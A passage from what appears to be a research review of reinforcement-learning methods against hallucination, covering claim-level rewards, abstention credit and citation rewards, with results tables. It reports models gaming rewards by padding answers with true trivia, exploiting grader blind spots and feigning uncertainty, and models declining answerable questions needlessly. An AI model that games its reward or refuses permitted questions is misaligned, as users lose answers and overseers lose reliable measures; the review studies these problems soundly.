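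Wang, Yang and colleagues tried two other ways to restore detail. In the first, a language model judge compared each answer with the original model's and rewarded the more informative one. This hardly raised the number of claims, possibly because the original model's long answers contained so many errors that the judge rated the short ones higher. In the second, the reward rose with the number of claims relative to the original answer. This made answers longer but gave the lowest accuracy on all three long-answer tests.

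For short questions, a right answer earned a reward of 1, declining earned 0.1 and a wrong answer earned 0. On SimpleQA, Qwen3-4B's wrong answers fell from 70.6% to 13.0% of questions. Its right answers also fell, from 2.7% to 1.8%, so it declined about 85% of the questions after training. On TriviaQA, its right answers rose from 33.7% to 45.4%, though the training data included other questions from the same collection.

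The effect on mathematics depended on the model. On AIME, a competition for strong school students, MiMo improved by 13 to 16 points. Qwen3-4B stayed at 62.5% on the 2024 problems and fell from 50.0% to 47.5% on the 2025 problems. When the grader ignored the reasoning, Qwen3-4B fell to 55.0% and 43.3%. The researchers suspect that their training data was worse than the data Qwen's developers used.

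In the first 40 steps of training, MiMo's rate of wrong answers on TriviaQA dropped steeply while its accuracy barely rose. Accuracy climbed only after the rate of wrong answers had levelled off. The main runs lasted 140 steps, and stopping at step 40 would have produced a model that had learned to decline questions but was barely more accurate.

The caution also depended on the wording of the prompt. In a separate run, half of the training prompts included an instruction to reply "I don't know" to unanswerable questions. When the researchers left this instruction out of the test prompts, the model's accuracy on unanswerable questions fell to zero.

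The researchers also tested whether the grader should check the reasoning that the model writes before its answer. Checking all of it took a lot of resources, and it improved results on FACTS Grounding but worsened them on LongFact, a set of questions that call for several paragraphs of facts. One likely cause is that the grader's count of false claims included ideas the model had tried and rejected. As a compromise, the researchers had the model summarise its reasoning and the grader check the summary. With this method, 76% of Qwen3-4B's claims in biographies had support, compared with 52% when the grader saw only the answer. For MiMo, it was slightly worse than checking the answer alone, at 27% against 33%.

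### Did one reward really keep more true claims?

The effects of the binary reward and the stricter one differ much less when the tests are matched. On unmatched tests, the binary reward seems to have removed only false claims, while the stricter one halved the detail in answers about documents. Wang, Yang and colleagues report total claims and the share with support, and multiplying the two gives the number of supported claims per answer.

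| Experiment and test | All claims | Supported before training | Supported claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen, Asai and colleagues, Qwen3-8B, biographies | 30.0 → 13.6 | 29% | 8.8 → 8.6 |
| Wang, Yang and colleagues, Qwen3-4B, biographies | 16.6 → 8.0 | 29% | 4.8 → 6.1 |
| Same model, LongFact | 22.6 → 14.7 | 90% | 20.3 → 14.3 |
| Same model, FACTS Grounding | 8.5 → 4.2 | 84% | 7.1 → 3.9 |

Both rewards roughly halved the length of biographies. A model whose claims are wrong 71% of the time can drop half of them without losing any true ones, but a model that is right 84% of the time would lose some. The binary reward might also have removed true claims on FACTS Grounding, but its developers did not run that test. The version of Qwen3-4B trained without checks on its reasoning did worse on biographies, falling from 4.8 supported claims to 2.7, so the gain in the second row isn't dependable.

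The KL penalty may explain part of what remains. When Chen, Asai and colleagues varied its weight, a model trained at 0.001 wrote very short answers and became less helpful, while one trained at 0.003 did not. A model trained with no KL penalty should be even more prone to short answers. But their main 8B model used the lower weight and kept its correct claims, so the safe weight probably depends on the model. Nobody has repeated the stricter training with the penalty restored.

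It could also matter whether the grader checks claims for support or only for contradictions. A true background remark that the document doesn't mention fails the first check but passes the second, so the stricter grader discourages such remarks. Chen, Asai and colleagues came closest to testing this when they changed their claim-level reward from the share of supported claims to the share of claims that nothing contradicted. Helpfulness still suffered because the model added true but less relevant statements, so the lenient standard doesn't protect helpfulness by itself. But padding can raise a share-based reward under either standard, and the two standards haven't been compared under all-or-nothing scoring.

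Both experiments used all-or-nothing scoring, so it can't explain the difference. Chen, Asai and colleagues credit this scoring with preventing reward hacking, whereas Wang, Yang and colleagues found that rewarding the share of supported claims gave slightly better claim accuracy. Wang, Yang and colleagues did not compare the two methods for helpfulness, which is where Chen, Asai and colleagues saw the damage.

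The most likely explanation is that most of the contrast comes from the starting error rate, with unknown amounts from the KL penalty, the standard of evidence and the early stopping. This is conjecture, because the experiments also differ in models and training questions. If it is right, it is a problem for assistants that answer from a written policy. Their task resembles FACTS Grounding more than biographies, and some of the claims they drop would be true exceptions and conditions that a customer needs.

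### Paying for detail

A developer could simply pay the model for supported claims. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues tested this on Llama-3.1-8B with the reward

R = F/(T + 1) + λ · log(1 + F) + μ · W

where T is the number of claims in the answer and F the number with support. W is 1 if a language model judge prefers the answer to the original model's and 0 otherwise. The first term rewards precision, the second detail and the third relevance and general quality. These are averages over six long-answer tests:

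| Reward | Share of claims supported | Supported claims per answer | Wins against original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and quality (μ = 0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three, λ = 0.01 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, λ = 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

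Rewarding detail improved both factual measures but made the answers worse, because the model learned to pad them. In an early experiment, a user asked who Leon Wildes was. The model replied that he was an immigration attorney, said that details of his work were not readily available, and then added many correct facts about immigration law.

The judge of overall quality fixed most of this. The team chose as its main model a version trained with no reward for detail (λ = 0), yet its answers contain 23% more supported claims than the original model's.

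Rewarding precision alone did not shorten answers here, although the theory might suggest it would. One reason may be the "+ 1" in the first term, which favours longer answers a little. An answer whose only claim is correct scores 0.5, while an answer with ten correct claims scores 0.91. Another may be that the team had first fine-tuned the model on examples, which left it with only 17.5 supported claims per answer, so it could still add more.

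The small Llama model itself judged answers during training, while GPT-4o, a stronger model, judged them for the win rates. This makes it less likely that the model merely learned to score well with one judge. However, no people rated the answers.

*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) discourages padding more directly, by subtracting points for answers that are too long or repetitive. It also combines a list of facts prepared before training with a general quality score.

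### A penalty that waits for competence

Dou and colleagues encountered both padding and excessive caution when they trained Baichuan-M3 to give medical advice. Their grader scores how well an answer meets a list of clinical criteria, from 0 to 1. A separate pipeline checks the answer's claims against medical sources. The total reward is the clinical score minus a penalty for claims that the sources refute or leave uncertain.

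This penalty differs from a simple deduction in two ways. To limit padding, the software groups claims with the same meaning and counts each group once, which should stop a model from repeating safe claims. It then weights each remaining claim by how closely it matches a sentence in the answer. The weights look less useful against varied padding, because a sentence of true trivia produces a claim that matches it closely and so gets a high weight.

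The other feature is a gate that scales the penalty with the clinical score, so that the model can learn medicine before being penalised for its mistakes. The penalty is almost off below a score of 0.75, at half strength at 0.85, and nearly at full strength above 0.95.

Because of the gate, improving an answer with many errors can lower its reward if the errors remain. Suppose 30% of an answer's claims, by weight, are bad. Its total reward is about 0.75 at a clinical score of 0.75, but about 0.65 at a clinical score of 0.95, where the full penalty applies. At around 8% bad claims, roughly the rate of the version trained without the penalty, the total reward merely stops rising near the middle of the gate.

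The results were still good. The share of claims that the sources refuted fell from 4.68% to 2.45%, and the share left uncertain fell from 3.64% to 2.07%. The score on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, was 65.1 with this training and 66.2 without it. In a separate comparison, a fixed penalty reduced false claims about as much but severely lowered the clinical score. This is some of the best evidence that the design of a penalty matters as well as its size.

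To check whether the model's false claims matched what it appeared to believe, Dou and colleagues also questioned it separately on the same facts. After training, 44.9% of the remaining false claims matched its beliefs, a higher share than before. They conclude that the training mainly stopped the model from contradicting its own knowledge and added no new knowledge. They also call the remaining errors predominantly honest, which is too strong because fewer than half matched the model's beliefs.

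Medical guidelines resemble rules, and the team counts correct knowledge applied in the wrong context as hallucination. But their pipeline extracts claims that make sense without that context, so it is better suited to catching a false statement about a drug than a true statement applied to the wrong patient.

### Grading the steps of the reasoning

A model can reach a right answer through false statements, and a reward for the final answer then reinforces those statements. In *The Hallucination Dilemma*, Li and Ng (2025) scored each sentence of the reasoning +1 if the evidence supported it, −1 if the evidence contradicted it and 0 if the evidence did neither.

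GRPO normally gives every word in an answer the same advantage, but their method then adjusts it sentence by sentence. If an answer has a positive advantage but one of its sentences contradicts the evidence, the method flips the sign for that sentence, so training makes it less likely. It also flips the sign for a supported sentence in a poor answer, so a correct step is rewarded even when the conclusion is wrong.

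Li and Ng trained three models on 2,000 questions with Wikipedia evidence and 8,000 mathematics problems. Qwen2.5-7B-Base improved from 38.2% to 58.4% truthful answers on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, and from 48.0% to 83.0% on a test of distinguishing correct answers from hallucinated ones. These gains are relative to the base model, and ordinary GRPO on the same data would have produced some of them. Training curves show the new method ahead of ordinary GRPO with answers of similar length, which suggests that the improvement didn't come from saying less. None of the hallucination tests required long answers.

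This penalty would often miss invented rules. If the evidence doesn't mention a 14-day limit, a sentence stating that limit scores 0 and keeps the advantage assigned to the whole answer. Training would then reinforce the invented limit whenever the final answer was right.

Ren, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *KnowRL*, also checked the model's reasoning, but they rewarded the share of facts in it that a knowledge base supported. They added 2 points for a right final answer, 1 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer. On 300 SimpleQA questions, training reduced DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's wrong answers from 78.0% to 57.7% and raised its refusals from 20.3% to 40.7%. The model gave only five right answers both before and after training, so the drop in wrong answers came entirely from declining more often.

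Checking the reasoning may have contributed little even to that. In the same comparison, TruthRL, the method mentioned earlier that rewards "I don't know", brought wrong answers down to 61.0%, a difference of ten questions from KnowRL. On harder reasoning tests, scores fell from 40.9% to 36.9% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, but rose from 30.0% to 33.3% on AIME 2025.

### Faithful summaries and creative writing

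A penalty for unsupported claims might also make a model write dull text in tasks where invention is welcome. To measure this, Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *HARPO*, trained Qwen3-4B at Huawei on summaries, questions about documents and creative writing. A text receives 1 point if the grader finds no hallucination, and only then can it receive a further reward for good writing. Otherwise, it receives a penalty equal to the share of the text that is unsupported.

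In this table, the hallucination rate is the share of summaries in which the grader found any unsupported content. The other two columns show scores from Arena-Hard, in which a language model judges answers to difficult prompts.

| Training | Hallucination rate | Creative writing | General prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.34% | 16.95 | 11.16 |
| Hallucination penalty only | 0.72% | 9.74 | 5.29 |
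| Writing reward only | 24.31% | 43.35 | 11.45 |
| Average of the two rewards | 3.73% | 28.83 | 5.63 |
| HARPO | 1.08% | 27.54 | 12.35 |

Training with only the hallucination penalty nearly halved both writing scores, and the summaries quickly became shorter. The hallucination rate more than tripled when training used only the writing reward. HARPO largely avoided both problems, though averaging the two rewards gave slightly better creative writing.

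Much of HARPO's success comes from the order of its training tasks. Training starts with 95% creative writing and ends with 5%. When Yu and colleagues mixed the tasks at random, the hallucination rate was 4.09%, and when they reversed the order it was 9.64%, worse than with no training. This suggests that the hallucination rate depends partly on which tasks come last, so later training on other tasks may undo some of the benefit.

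All of these figures come from single runs. The same grader measured hallucination and assigned the reward, so a model that had learned to exploit the grader's blind spots would look just as faithful as one that hallucinated less. Yu and colleagues acknowledge this problem.

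## Training experiments: rewarding "I don't know"

The penalties on long answers made models decline more questions as a side effect, but a developer can also reward declining directly. This is worth trying because ordinary reinforcement learning on right answers makes models decline less often. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) trained four small models on competition mathematics, giving 1 point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a refusal. Afterwards the models declined far fewer unanswerable questions. Their refusal rates were low to begin with, and in some cases fell by more than 80% relative to that starting rate. On one set of unanswerable problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined 30% before training and 8% after.

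### The hallucination tax and a partial refund

To teach the models to decline again, Shi and colleagues had OpenAI's o3-mini rewrite solvable problems to make them unsolvable. It could delete a necessary fact, make one vague, add an impossible condition, ask about something not in the problem, or remove the question itself. In one problem, someone writes consecutive whole numbers starting at 1 on a blackboard and erases one, and the solver must find the erased number from the average of the rest. The rewritten version leaves out that the numbers start at 1. A model with ordinary training assumed that there were 18 numbers and answered 37, which is much like inventing a rule because the problem didn't include that condition.

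The researchers replaced 10% of the training problems with rewritten ones, on which only "I don't know" earned a point. Two of the researchers checked a sample by hand and found that about 87% of the problems rewritten by o3-mini were unanswerable. For roughly one in eight, training may therefore have rewarded the model for declining a problem it could have solved.

The first figure in each cell of this table comes from ordinary training, and the second comes from training with the rewritten problems. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, and AMC 2023 is a mathematics competition.

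| Model | Unanswerable maths declined | Unanswerable factual questions declined | GSM8K accuracy | AMC 2023 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | 90% → 88% | 55% → 47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | 90% → 85% | 57% → 50% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | 83% → 79% | 15% → 12% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% | 80% → 80% | 57% → 47% |

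Part of the large drop in AMC scores is probably noise, because the test has only 40 problems and the smallest model lost 10 points on it while barely learning to decline. Accuracy fell more clearly when a larger share of the training problems were unanswerable. When they made up half of the training data, Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy fell from about 55% to 45% and Llama's from 36% to 25%.

Because training contained only mathematics, Shi and colleagues take the results on factual questions as evidence that the models had learned to recognise the limits of their knowledge. But they tested only unanswerable factual questions, so a model that declined every one would score 100%, and a score of 99% could reflect either good judgement or a blanket refusal.

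### A score between right and wrong

Unanswerable problems teach a model to notice missing information. They don't directly teach it to notice that it lacks an answer other people know. For that, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, gave 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer. They trained on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and tested on CRAG and three other sets. These are averages over the four sets:

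| Model | Training | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, with retrieved documents | None | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% |
| | Right-or-wrong reward | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% |
| | Three-valued reward | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, from memory | None | 22.7% | 61.4% | 15.9% |
| | Right-or-wrong reward | 28.6% | 70.6% | 0.8% |
| | Three-valued reward | 18.6% | 12.9% | 68.5% |

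The rows for the right-or-wrong reward show the hallucination tax on factual questions. Both models almost entirely stopped declining to answer, and Qwen gave more wrong answers than before training.

The researchers' headline figure of 28.9% fewer hallucinations is Llama's drop from 47.7% to 18.8%, measured in percentage points. The relative reduction is about 61%. Llama's share of correct answers was 7.8 points lower than with the right-or-wrong reward, though still higher than before training. When answering from memory, Qwen ended up less accurate than before training.

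Wei and colleagues argue that the models decline because they recognise what they don't know, not because they are too cautious. The trained Llama declined 84.5% of the CRAG questions that almost no method could answer. This is good evidence that it declines hard questions, but it doesn't show how many easier ones it declines needlessly, which they don't report.

The result also depended heavily on the grader. When the researchers replaced the language model that judged answers with an exact-match program, Llama declined to answer about 96% of CRAG questions and got essentially none right. The program had marked many right answers wrong because their wording differed from the reference. A grader that rejected correct paraphrases of a refund clause could train a shop's assistant to stop discussing refunds.

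### How much credit should an abstention earn?

In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) varied the score for "I don't know" between −0.5 and 0.3. Right answers scored 1 and wrong answers scored −1. They used MedMCQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams, and added "I don't know" to the four options. The threshold column comes from the formula in the theory section.

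| Score for "I don't know" | Answering pays above | Granite-3.3-2B: right / wrong / declined | Qwen-3-4B: right / wrong / declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49% / 51% / 0% | 61% / 39% / 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46% / 46% / 7% | 60% / 33% / 7% |
| 0 | 50% | 15% / 6% / 78% | 56% / 27% / 16% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0% / 0% / 100% | 48% / 10% / 41% |

The results fit the theory quite well. Random guessing among four options is right 25% of the time, so at a score of −0.5 a model has no reason to decline, and neither model did. Granite, which is right about half the time, started declining most questions when the threshold reached 50%.

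Granite answered no questions when "I don't know" scored 0.3, which is more caution than the formula requires. At a score of 0, it was right on about 71% of the questions it answered. That is above the 65% threshold, so it should have kept answering some of them at 0.3. But the test had only about 100 questions, so a difference of a few points means little.

Jha and colleagues conclude that moderate credit for "I don't know" reduces wrong answers without a severe loss of accuracy. That understates the loss at the upper end of their range. Qwen got 67.5% right before training, when it had no option to decline, and 48% right after training with a score of 0.3 for that answer.

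The same method failed on open-ended mathematics. Granite almost never said "I don't know", so training had almost no abstentions to reward, and the model still answered every question afterwards. To produce some abstentions, the researchers first fine-tuned it on examples with a random 30% of the answers replaced by "I don't know". After reinforcement learning, this version got 35% right and 26% wrong, compared with 66% right and 34% wrong for the version that never declined. Replacing the answers to questions Granite had got wrong, rather than a random selection, worked even less well. Granite then said "I don't know" about 60% of the time before reinforcement learning started, and the researchers think it never recovered.

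### Labels that go stale

The older way to teach abstention is to fine-tune the model on examples labelled "I don't know". A developer asks the model each training question one or more times, keeps the correct answer for questions the model does well on, and replaces it with "I don't know" for those it does badly on. The model then learns to imitate these examples.

Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice*, report that this cut a model's correct answers on TriviaQA from 45% to 29%. One of the two causes they identify is that similar questions can get opposite labels. For example, a model may know which city O'Hare airport serves but not which city Rockford airport serves. Training it to answer the first question and say "I don't know" to the second makes the two cases harder for it to tell apart.

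The other cause is that a model changes during training while its labels stay fixed. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on multiple-choice questions it already answered well, then retested it on the full set of questions. The probability it gave to the right answer rose on 69% of the questions where it had been below 50%. The model still got some of these questions wrong, but many "I don't know" labels were on questions it was getting better at.

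Their method, CRaFT, therefore drops poorly answered questions on which the model is improving, and chooses the rest partly by how certain the model is. It improved their combined score in nearly every test, mostly by reducing wrong answers. But in seven of eight comparisons, the model also got fewer questions right than with the simple labels. On TriviaQA, Llama-3-8B got 66.8% right before training, 45.4% with simple labels and 43.5% with CRaFT.

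Reinforcement learning avoids much of this problem because it grades the model's current answers. Labels for unanswerable problems also stay correct, since a problem with a missing fact is unsolvable however much the model learns. But labels can go stale if the reward depends on an earlier test of what the model knew, as in one reward that Wei and colleagues tried. They sampled 256 answers to each training question and, if none was right, gave 1 point for declining and −1 for anything else, including a right answer the model learned later. For Llama, this did slightly worse than the plain three-valued reward.

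Another likely reason it didn't help is that GRPO cancels out the size of the reward on questions the model can't answer, as the theory section showed. Giving a score of 1 instead of 0 for declining to answer therefore changes nothing on those questions.

### Credit that follows the model's ability

In *To Answer or to Abstain*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) had more success with a reward of this kind, called AWA-RL. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer questions by searching Wikipedia in several steps. Wrong answers scored 0 and right ones 1.

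Che and colleagues first tried a fixed credit for declining. When they started from the original model, a credit of only 0.05 led it to decline 99.9% of questions. GRPO's cancellation can explain this too, since most groups contain no right answer while the model is still bad at searching. Declining is also much easier than searching in several steps. They note that other teams had run into such an "abstention trap" and treated it as an engineering obstacle.

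AWA-RL sets the credit separately for each question. The researchers measure how often an earlier version of the model answers the question correctly. If that share is p, the basic credit for declining is

1 − p^γ

where γ is a "courage" factor between 0 and 1, and p counts as at least 0.05. With γ = 0.2, a question the model gets right 80% of the time earns a credit of about 0.04 for declining, and one it gets right 20% of the time earns about 0.28. Answering pays if p is above roughly 25%. With γ = 1 the figure would be 50%.

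In a second adjustment, the software lowers the credit for declining if the model declines more questions in a batch than its measured ability would suggest. The credit can fall below zero if necessary. This matters because, given the cancellation, only a negative credit discourages declining in a group without a right answer.

The next table shows results for a model that had first learned to search from 5,000 examples.

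| Credit for declining | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.2% | 43.6% | 1.2% |
| Fixed at 0.2 | 48.8% | 27.3% | 23.9% |
| Fixed at 0.8 | 42.6% | 13.3% | 44.1% |
| AWA-RL, γ = 0.2 | 52.9% | 27.9% | 19.2% |

AWA-RL avoided about as many wrong answers as the fixed credit of 0.2 and kept 4.1 points more right answers. This is the clearest evidence so far that a reward can make abstention more selective, although it comes from one small model and one kind of task. *TIAR*, described earlier, also varies the credit with difficulty, but its trial showed almost no benefit. Its credit equals 1 − 2p, which changes how strongly training pushes the model but leaves the threshold for answering at 50%.

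Zhang and colleagues also tested the remedy for the hallucination tax by mixing unanswerable questions into the training data, and the results depended on the starting model. When 30% of the training questions were unanswerable, the original model declined 52% of test questions and its accuracy fell from 47% to 31%. The model that had already learned to search declined only 2%. It had almost never declined before this training, so the reward had few abstentions to reinforce, much like Granite on mathematics.

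They warn that models tend to know less about minority cultures and languages with little written material, so their method could make a model decline questions about them more often. The same might happen with questions about the laws of small jurisdictions.

### Confidence from agreement

An and Xu (2025), in *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward*, measure the model's knowledge during training. The model outputs a short answer followed by "sure" or "unsure", and "unsure" counts as abstaining. For each question, they sample ten answers and group those with the same meaning. An answer earns a confidence reward if it is marked "sure" and its group has at least five answers, or if it is marked "unsure" and its group is smaller.

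A separate reward for right answers was essential. Without it, the model said "unsure" about almost everything, because it could get the confidence reward by giving scattered wrong answers and expressing doubt about all of them. Che and colleagues predicted this kind of cheating when a model is rewarded only for honesty.

The researchers trained on one set of factual questions, Pararel, and tested on three others as well. These are the shares of right answers before and after training:

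| Model | Pararel | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | SciQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 48.8% → 59.4% | 68.4% → 61.7% | 37.1% → 21.7% | 65.3% → 52.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 44.1% → 51.9% | 51.7% → 51.3% | 27.6% → 20.4% | 68.8% → 58.0% |

Accuracy rose on the kind of question used in training and fell by up to 15 points on every other kind. This is still an improvement over older methods that used fixed labels, which usually lost far more accuracy on the unfamiliar sets.

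Agreement among samples is also a poor way to detect invented rules. If the shop's assistant cites an invented 14-day limit in nine samples out of ten, those nine answers form a large group, and the confidence reward trains the assistant to be sure of the limit. Only the reward for right answers discourages this.

### Saying what is missing

A bare "I don't know" is often of little use. Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026), in *Abstain-R1*, trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to explain why it couldn't answer. On an unanswerable question, the model gets a reward of 0.3 for saying "I don't know" and another 0.7 for correctly naming the missing information. A small language model checks the explanation against a reference. On an answerable question, the reward is 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong answer and −1 for declining to answer.

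The model was first fine-tuned on 4,600 examples of reasoning, answers and useful abstentions, then trained with reinforcement learning on the rewritten mathematics problems from the hallucination tax study, about 30% of which were unanswerable. The test covers many subjects.

| Version | Answerable: right | Answerable: declined | Unanswerable: declined | Unanswerable: declined with the correct reason |
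|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 48.8% | 18.8% | 9.4% | 0.6% |
| Trained without unanswerable questions | 67.5% | 0.5% | 4.4% | 3.1% |
| No penalty for needless abstention | 46.1% | 36.2% | 82.4% | 63.8% |
| No reward for the explanation | 55.9% | 17.2% | 64.5% | 50.2% |
| Full method | 57.2% | 20.4% | 68.1% | 55.1% |

The original model declined answerable questions twice as often as unanswerable ones, so its abstentions were worse than random. The full method fixed this, and the trained model's explanations were usually correct. The model learned to explain mostly from the initial examples, since removing the reward for explanations lowered the last column by only about 5 points.

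The penalty for needless abstention made a large difference to when declining is the better choice. Suppose the model gets 70% of answerable questions right and, when information is missing, correctly identifies what is missing 80% of the time. Without the penalty, declining earns more reward on average than answering once the chance that a question is unanswerable exceeds 45%. With the penalty, that chance must exceed 66%.

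On answerable questions, the full method's accuracy was 10.3 points lower than that of the version trained without unanswerable questions. It also declined to answer about 20% of them, while the other version declined almost none. Liang and colleagues say that the gains don't come from sacrificing performance on answerable questions, which is true in comparison with the original model.

Requiring a reason should help with rules, because the useless apology to the kettle customer would earn only 0.3. But an abstention with an invented reason also earns 0.3, while answering an unanswerable question earns nothing. When the model declines an answerable question, it presumably claims that something is missing when it isn't. An assistant trained this way might tell the customer it needs a warranty number that the policy never mentions.

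### When the documents fall short

An assistant working from a written policy has to decide whether the policy answers the question. Rajapakse and de Rijke (2026), in *Reward Shaping for Robust Refusal in Small Language Models*, used PPO to train Llama-3.2-3B to make this kind of decision. They took questions from BeerQA, which require combining several Wikipedia passages, and made some unanswerable by replacing the relevant passages with similar but unhelpful ones. The reward favoured right answers and correct refusals. It also included a relevance score, positive only if a separate ranking model scored the model's reasoning as more relevant to the question than any single document.

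Training raised correct refusals from 63% to 90% on average, and accuracy with all the evidence present from 43% to 54%. It also raised the share of answerable questions that the model declined:

| Training | BeerQA | BioASQ | PubMedQA | StrategyQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.5% | 12.3% | 10.8% | 9.2% | 9.9% |
| Without the relevance reward | 11.4% | 27.4% | 40.6% | 64.2% | 35.9% |
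| With the relevance reward | 8.8% | 18.0% | 31.6% | 54.6% | 28.2% |

Needless refusals hardly increased on BeerQA, the source of the training questions, but they roughly tripled on PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions, and rose sixfold on StrategyQA. When the researchers added irrelevant documents to the relevant ones, the trained model declined to answer 86% of the answerable StrategyQA questions.

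StrategyQA questions, like questions about how a rule applies, need a step of reasoning that the documents often don't spell out. A refund policy may cover "faulty goods" without mentioning kettles, and a model that declines whenever the text doesn't state the answer directly couldn't tell a customer whether a faulty kettle is covered. The relevance reward reduced the problem, but it doesn't measure whether a statement is true, so an invented deadline would still count as highly relevant to a question about refunds.

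Supplied documents can also have flaws that are harder to spot than a missing passage. *RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) tested over 30 models from 2025 and earlier on altered questions and documents. The alterations removed facts or added ambiguities, contradictions, false premises, requests for opinions, or requests for more detail than the text contained. Mild alterations left the question answerable. To succeed on the others, a model had to decline to answer and give the right kind of reason.

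The best model, Claude Sonnet 4, did so in 73.0% of cases with a single document. With several documents, DeepSeek-R1 scored highest at 47.4%, and Claude Sonnet 4 fell to 36.1%. On the single-document test, models that missed fewer necessary refusals tended to make more needless ones, with a correlation of −0.78. GPT-4o missed only 4.3% of necessary refusals but declined over 60% of the questions it should have answered. All the leading models had answered the original questions correctly, so small flaws in the text were enough to make GPT-4o refuse.

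The models also often misidentified the flaw. When a question asked for more detail than the document contained, they blamed missing information 82% of the time on average. That mistake is fairly harmless, but overlooking a contradiction would be worse. If one refund page allowed 14 days and another allowed 30, the assistant could state either limit as the rule. When given several documents, the models answered on average 44% of the questions whose sources contradicted each other.

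### What caution costs

The simplest measure of over-abstention is the share of answerable questions a model declines, but this overstates the problem because the model would have got some of those questions wrong. An and Xu instead count abstentions on questions the model answered correctly before training. This better reflects how many correct answers are lost, but it misses questions the model could have learned to answer.

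Scores that combine accuracy and caution can hide the loss or even reward mistakes. An and Xu criticise an older "reliability score" that, on a test of only unanswerable questions, gives 0 to a model that declines every question and 0.25 to one that guesses half the time. The score that Zhu and colleagues used for CRaFT is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, with wrong answers weighted by the original model's ratio of right to wrong. An answer therefore raises the score on average only if its chance of being right exceeds the original model's accuracy, so the score rewards more caution in models that were more accurate to begin with.

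A fairer test of whether caution has drawbacks compares a cautious model with one that had similar training but little or no incentive to decline to answer. Four of the studies allow this comparison. The figures are in percentage points.

| Experiment | Right answers lost | Wrong answers avoided |
|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues, Llama with retrieved documents | 7.8 | 28.9 |
| Same study, Qwen from memory | 10.0 | 57.7 |
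| Jha and colleagues, Qwen, score of 0.3 against −0.5 | 12.6 | 29.0 |
| Zhang and colleagues, fixed credit of 0.2 | 6.4 | 16.3 |
| Same study, AWA-RL | 2.3 | 15.7 |
| Liang and colleagues, answerable questions only | 10.3 | 9.6 |

Every model gave fewer right answers. The number of wrong answers avoided for each right answer lost ranged from about seven with AWA-RL to about one with Abstain-R1. The last row leaves out Abstain-R1's main benefit, which is that it declined 68% of unanswerable questions instead of 4%. But on answerable questions, its additional abstentions were only slightly better than declining at random.

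Claims that training a model to be cautious only slightly reduces its accuracy are usually based on a comparison with the untrained model. Reinforcement learning often improves accuracy for other reasons, such as better reasoning or better use of documents, and these gains can hide the loss of correct answers to abstention. Wang, Yang and colleagues also used the untrained model as the baseline when they reported a rise in TriviaQA accuracy with their stricter grader.

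How much over-abstention researchers find also depends on which questions they test. In the experiments by An and Xu and by Rajapakse and de Rijke, there was little or none on the kind of question used in training and much more on most other kinds. The Llama model that Wei and colleagues trained on CRAG showed a milder version of this pattern when it had retrieved documents. Its accuracy was 3.7 points lower with the three-valued reward than with the right-or-wrong reward on CRAG, and between 5.8 and 11.1 points lower on the other three sets. A company that trained its assistant on refund questions and tested it only on those could therefore miss most of the over-abstention, which might appear when customers asked about warranties.

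## Training experiments: rewarding citations of retrieved sources

A developer can reward a model for citing sources for its claims, rather than for declining to answer. The model searches for sources and attaches one to each claim, and a grader checks them. Models trained this way cite much more accurately, although it is hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from the citation reward.

Early experiments relied on human judgement. For WebGPT (2021), Nakano, Hilton and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 to search the web, collect passages and write answers that cited them. People compared pairs of answers, and a reward model learned to predict which they would prefer. The team warned that such training could encourage the model to choose sources that would persuade the raters rather than a fair selection of the evidence.

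GopherCite (2022), from Menick, Trebacz and colleagues at DeepMind, had to back its answers with quotations. The software restricted its quotations to text that appeared word for word in a retrieved page, and human raters judged whether each quotation supported the answer. The raters found 80% of its answers to one set of factual questions both plausible and supported. The team pointed out that a supported answer can still be false.

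### How DR Tulu scores a citation

Language models now do most of this judging. In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train an 8-billion-parameter model that searches the web and scientific papers and writes long reports. The model was first released in November 2025. The main reward comes from rubrics, which list the points a good answer to a particular question should cover. A separate reward scores the citations.

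Each passage the model retrieves has an identifier, and the model cites a passage by attaching its identifier to a claim. The grader then makes four checks:

1. What share of the distinct identifiers in the answer belong to passages the model really retrieved? Call this share V. It is 0 if the answer cites nothing.
2. Do the passages cited for a claim support it? The claim's support score r is 1 for full support, 0.5 for partial support and 0 for none.
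3. If a claim has no citation, did it need one? If so, r is 0. If not, as with a linking sentence, r is 1.
4. Are the cited passages relevant to the claim? The relevance score p is 1 or 0, and uncited claims get 1.

Shao and colleagues call r recall and p precision, and combine them for each claim as

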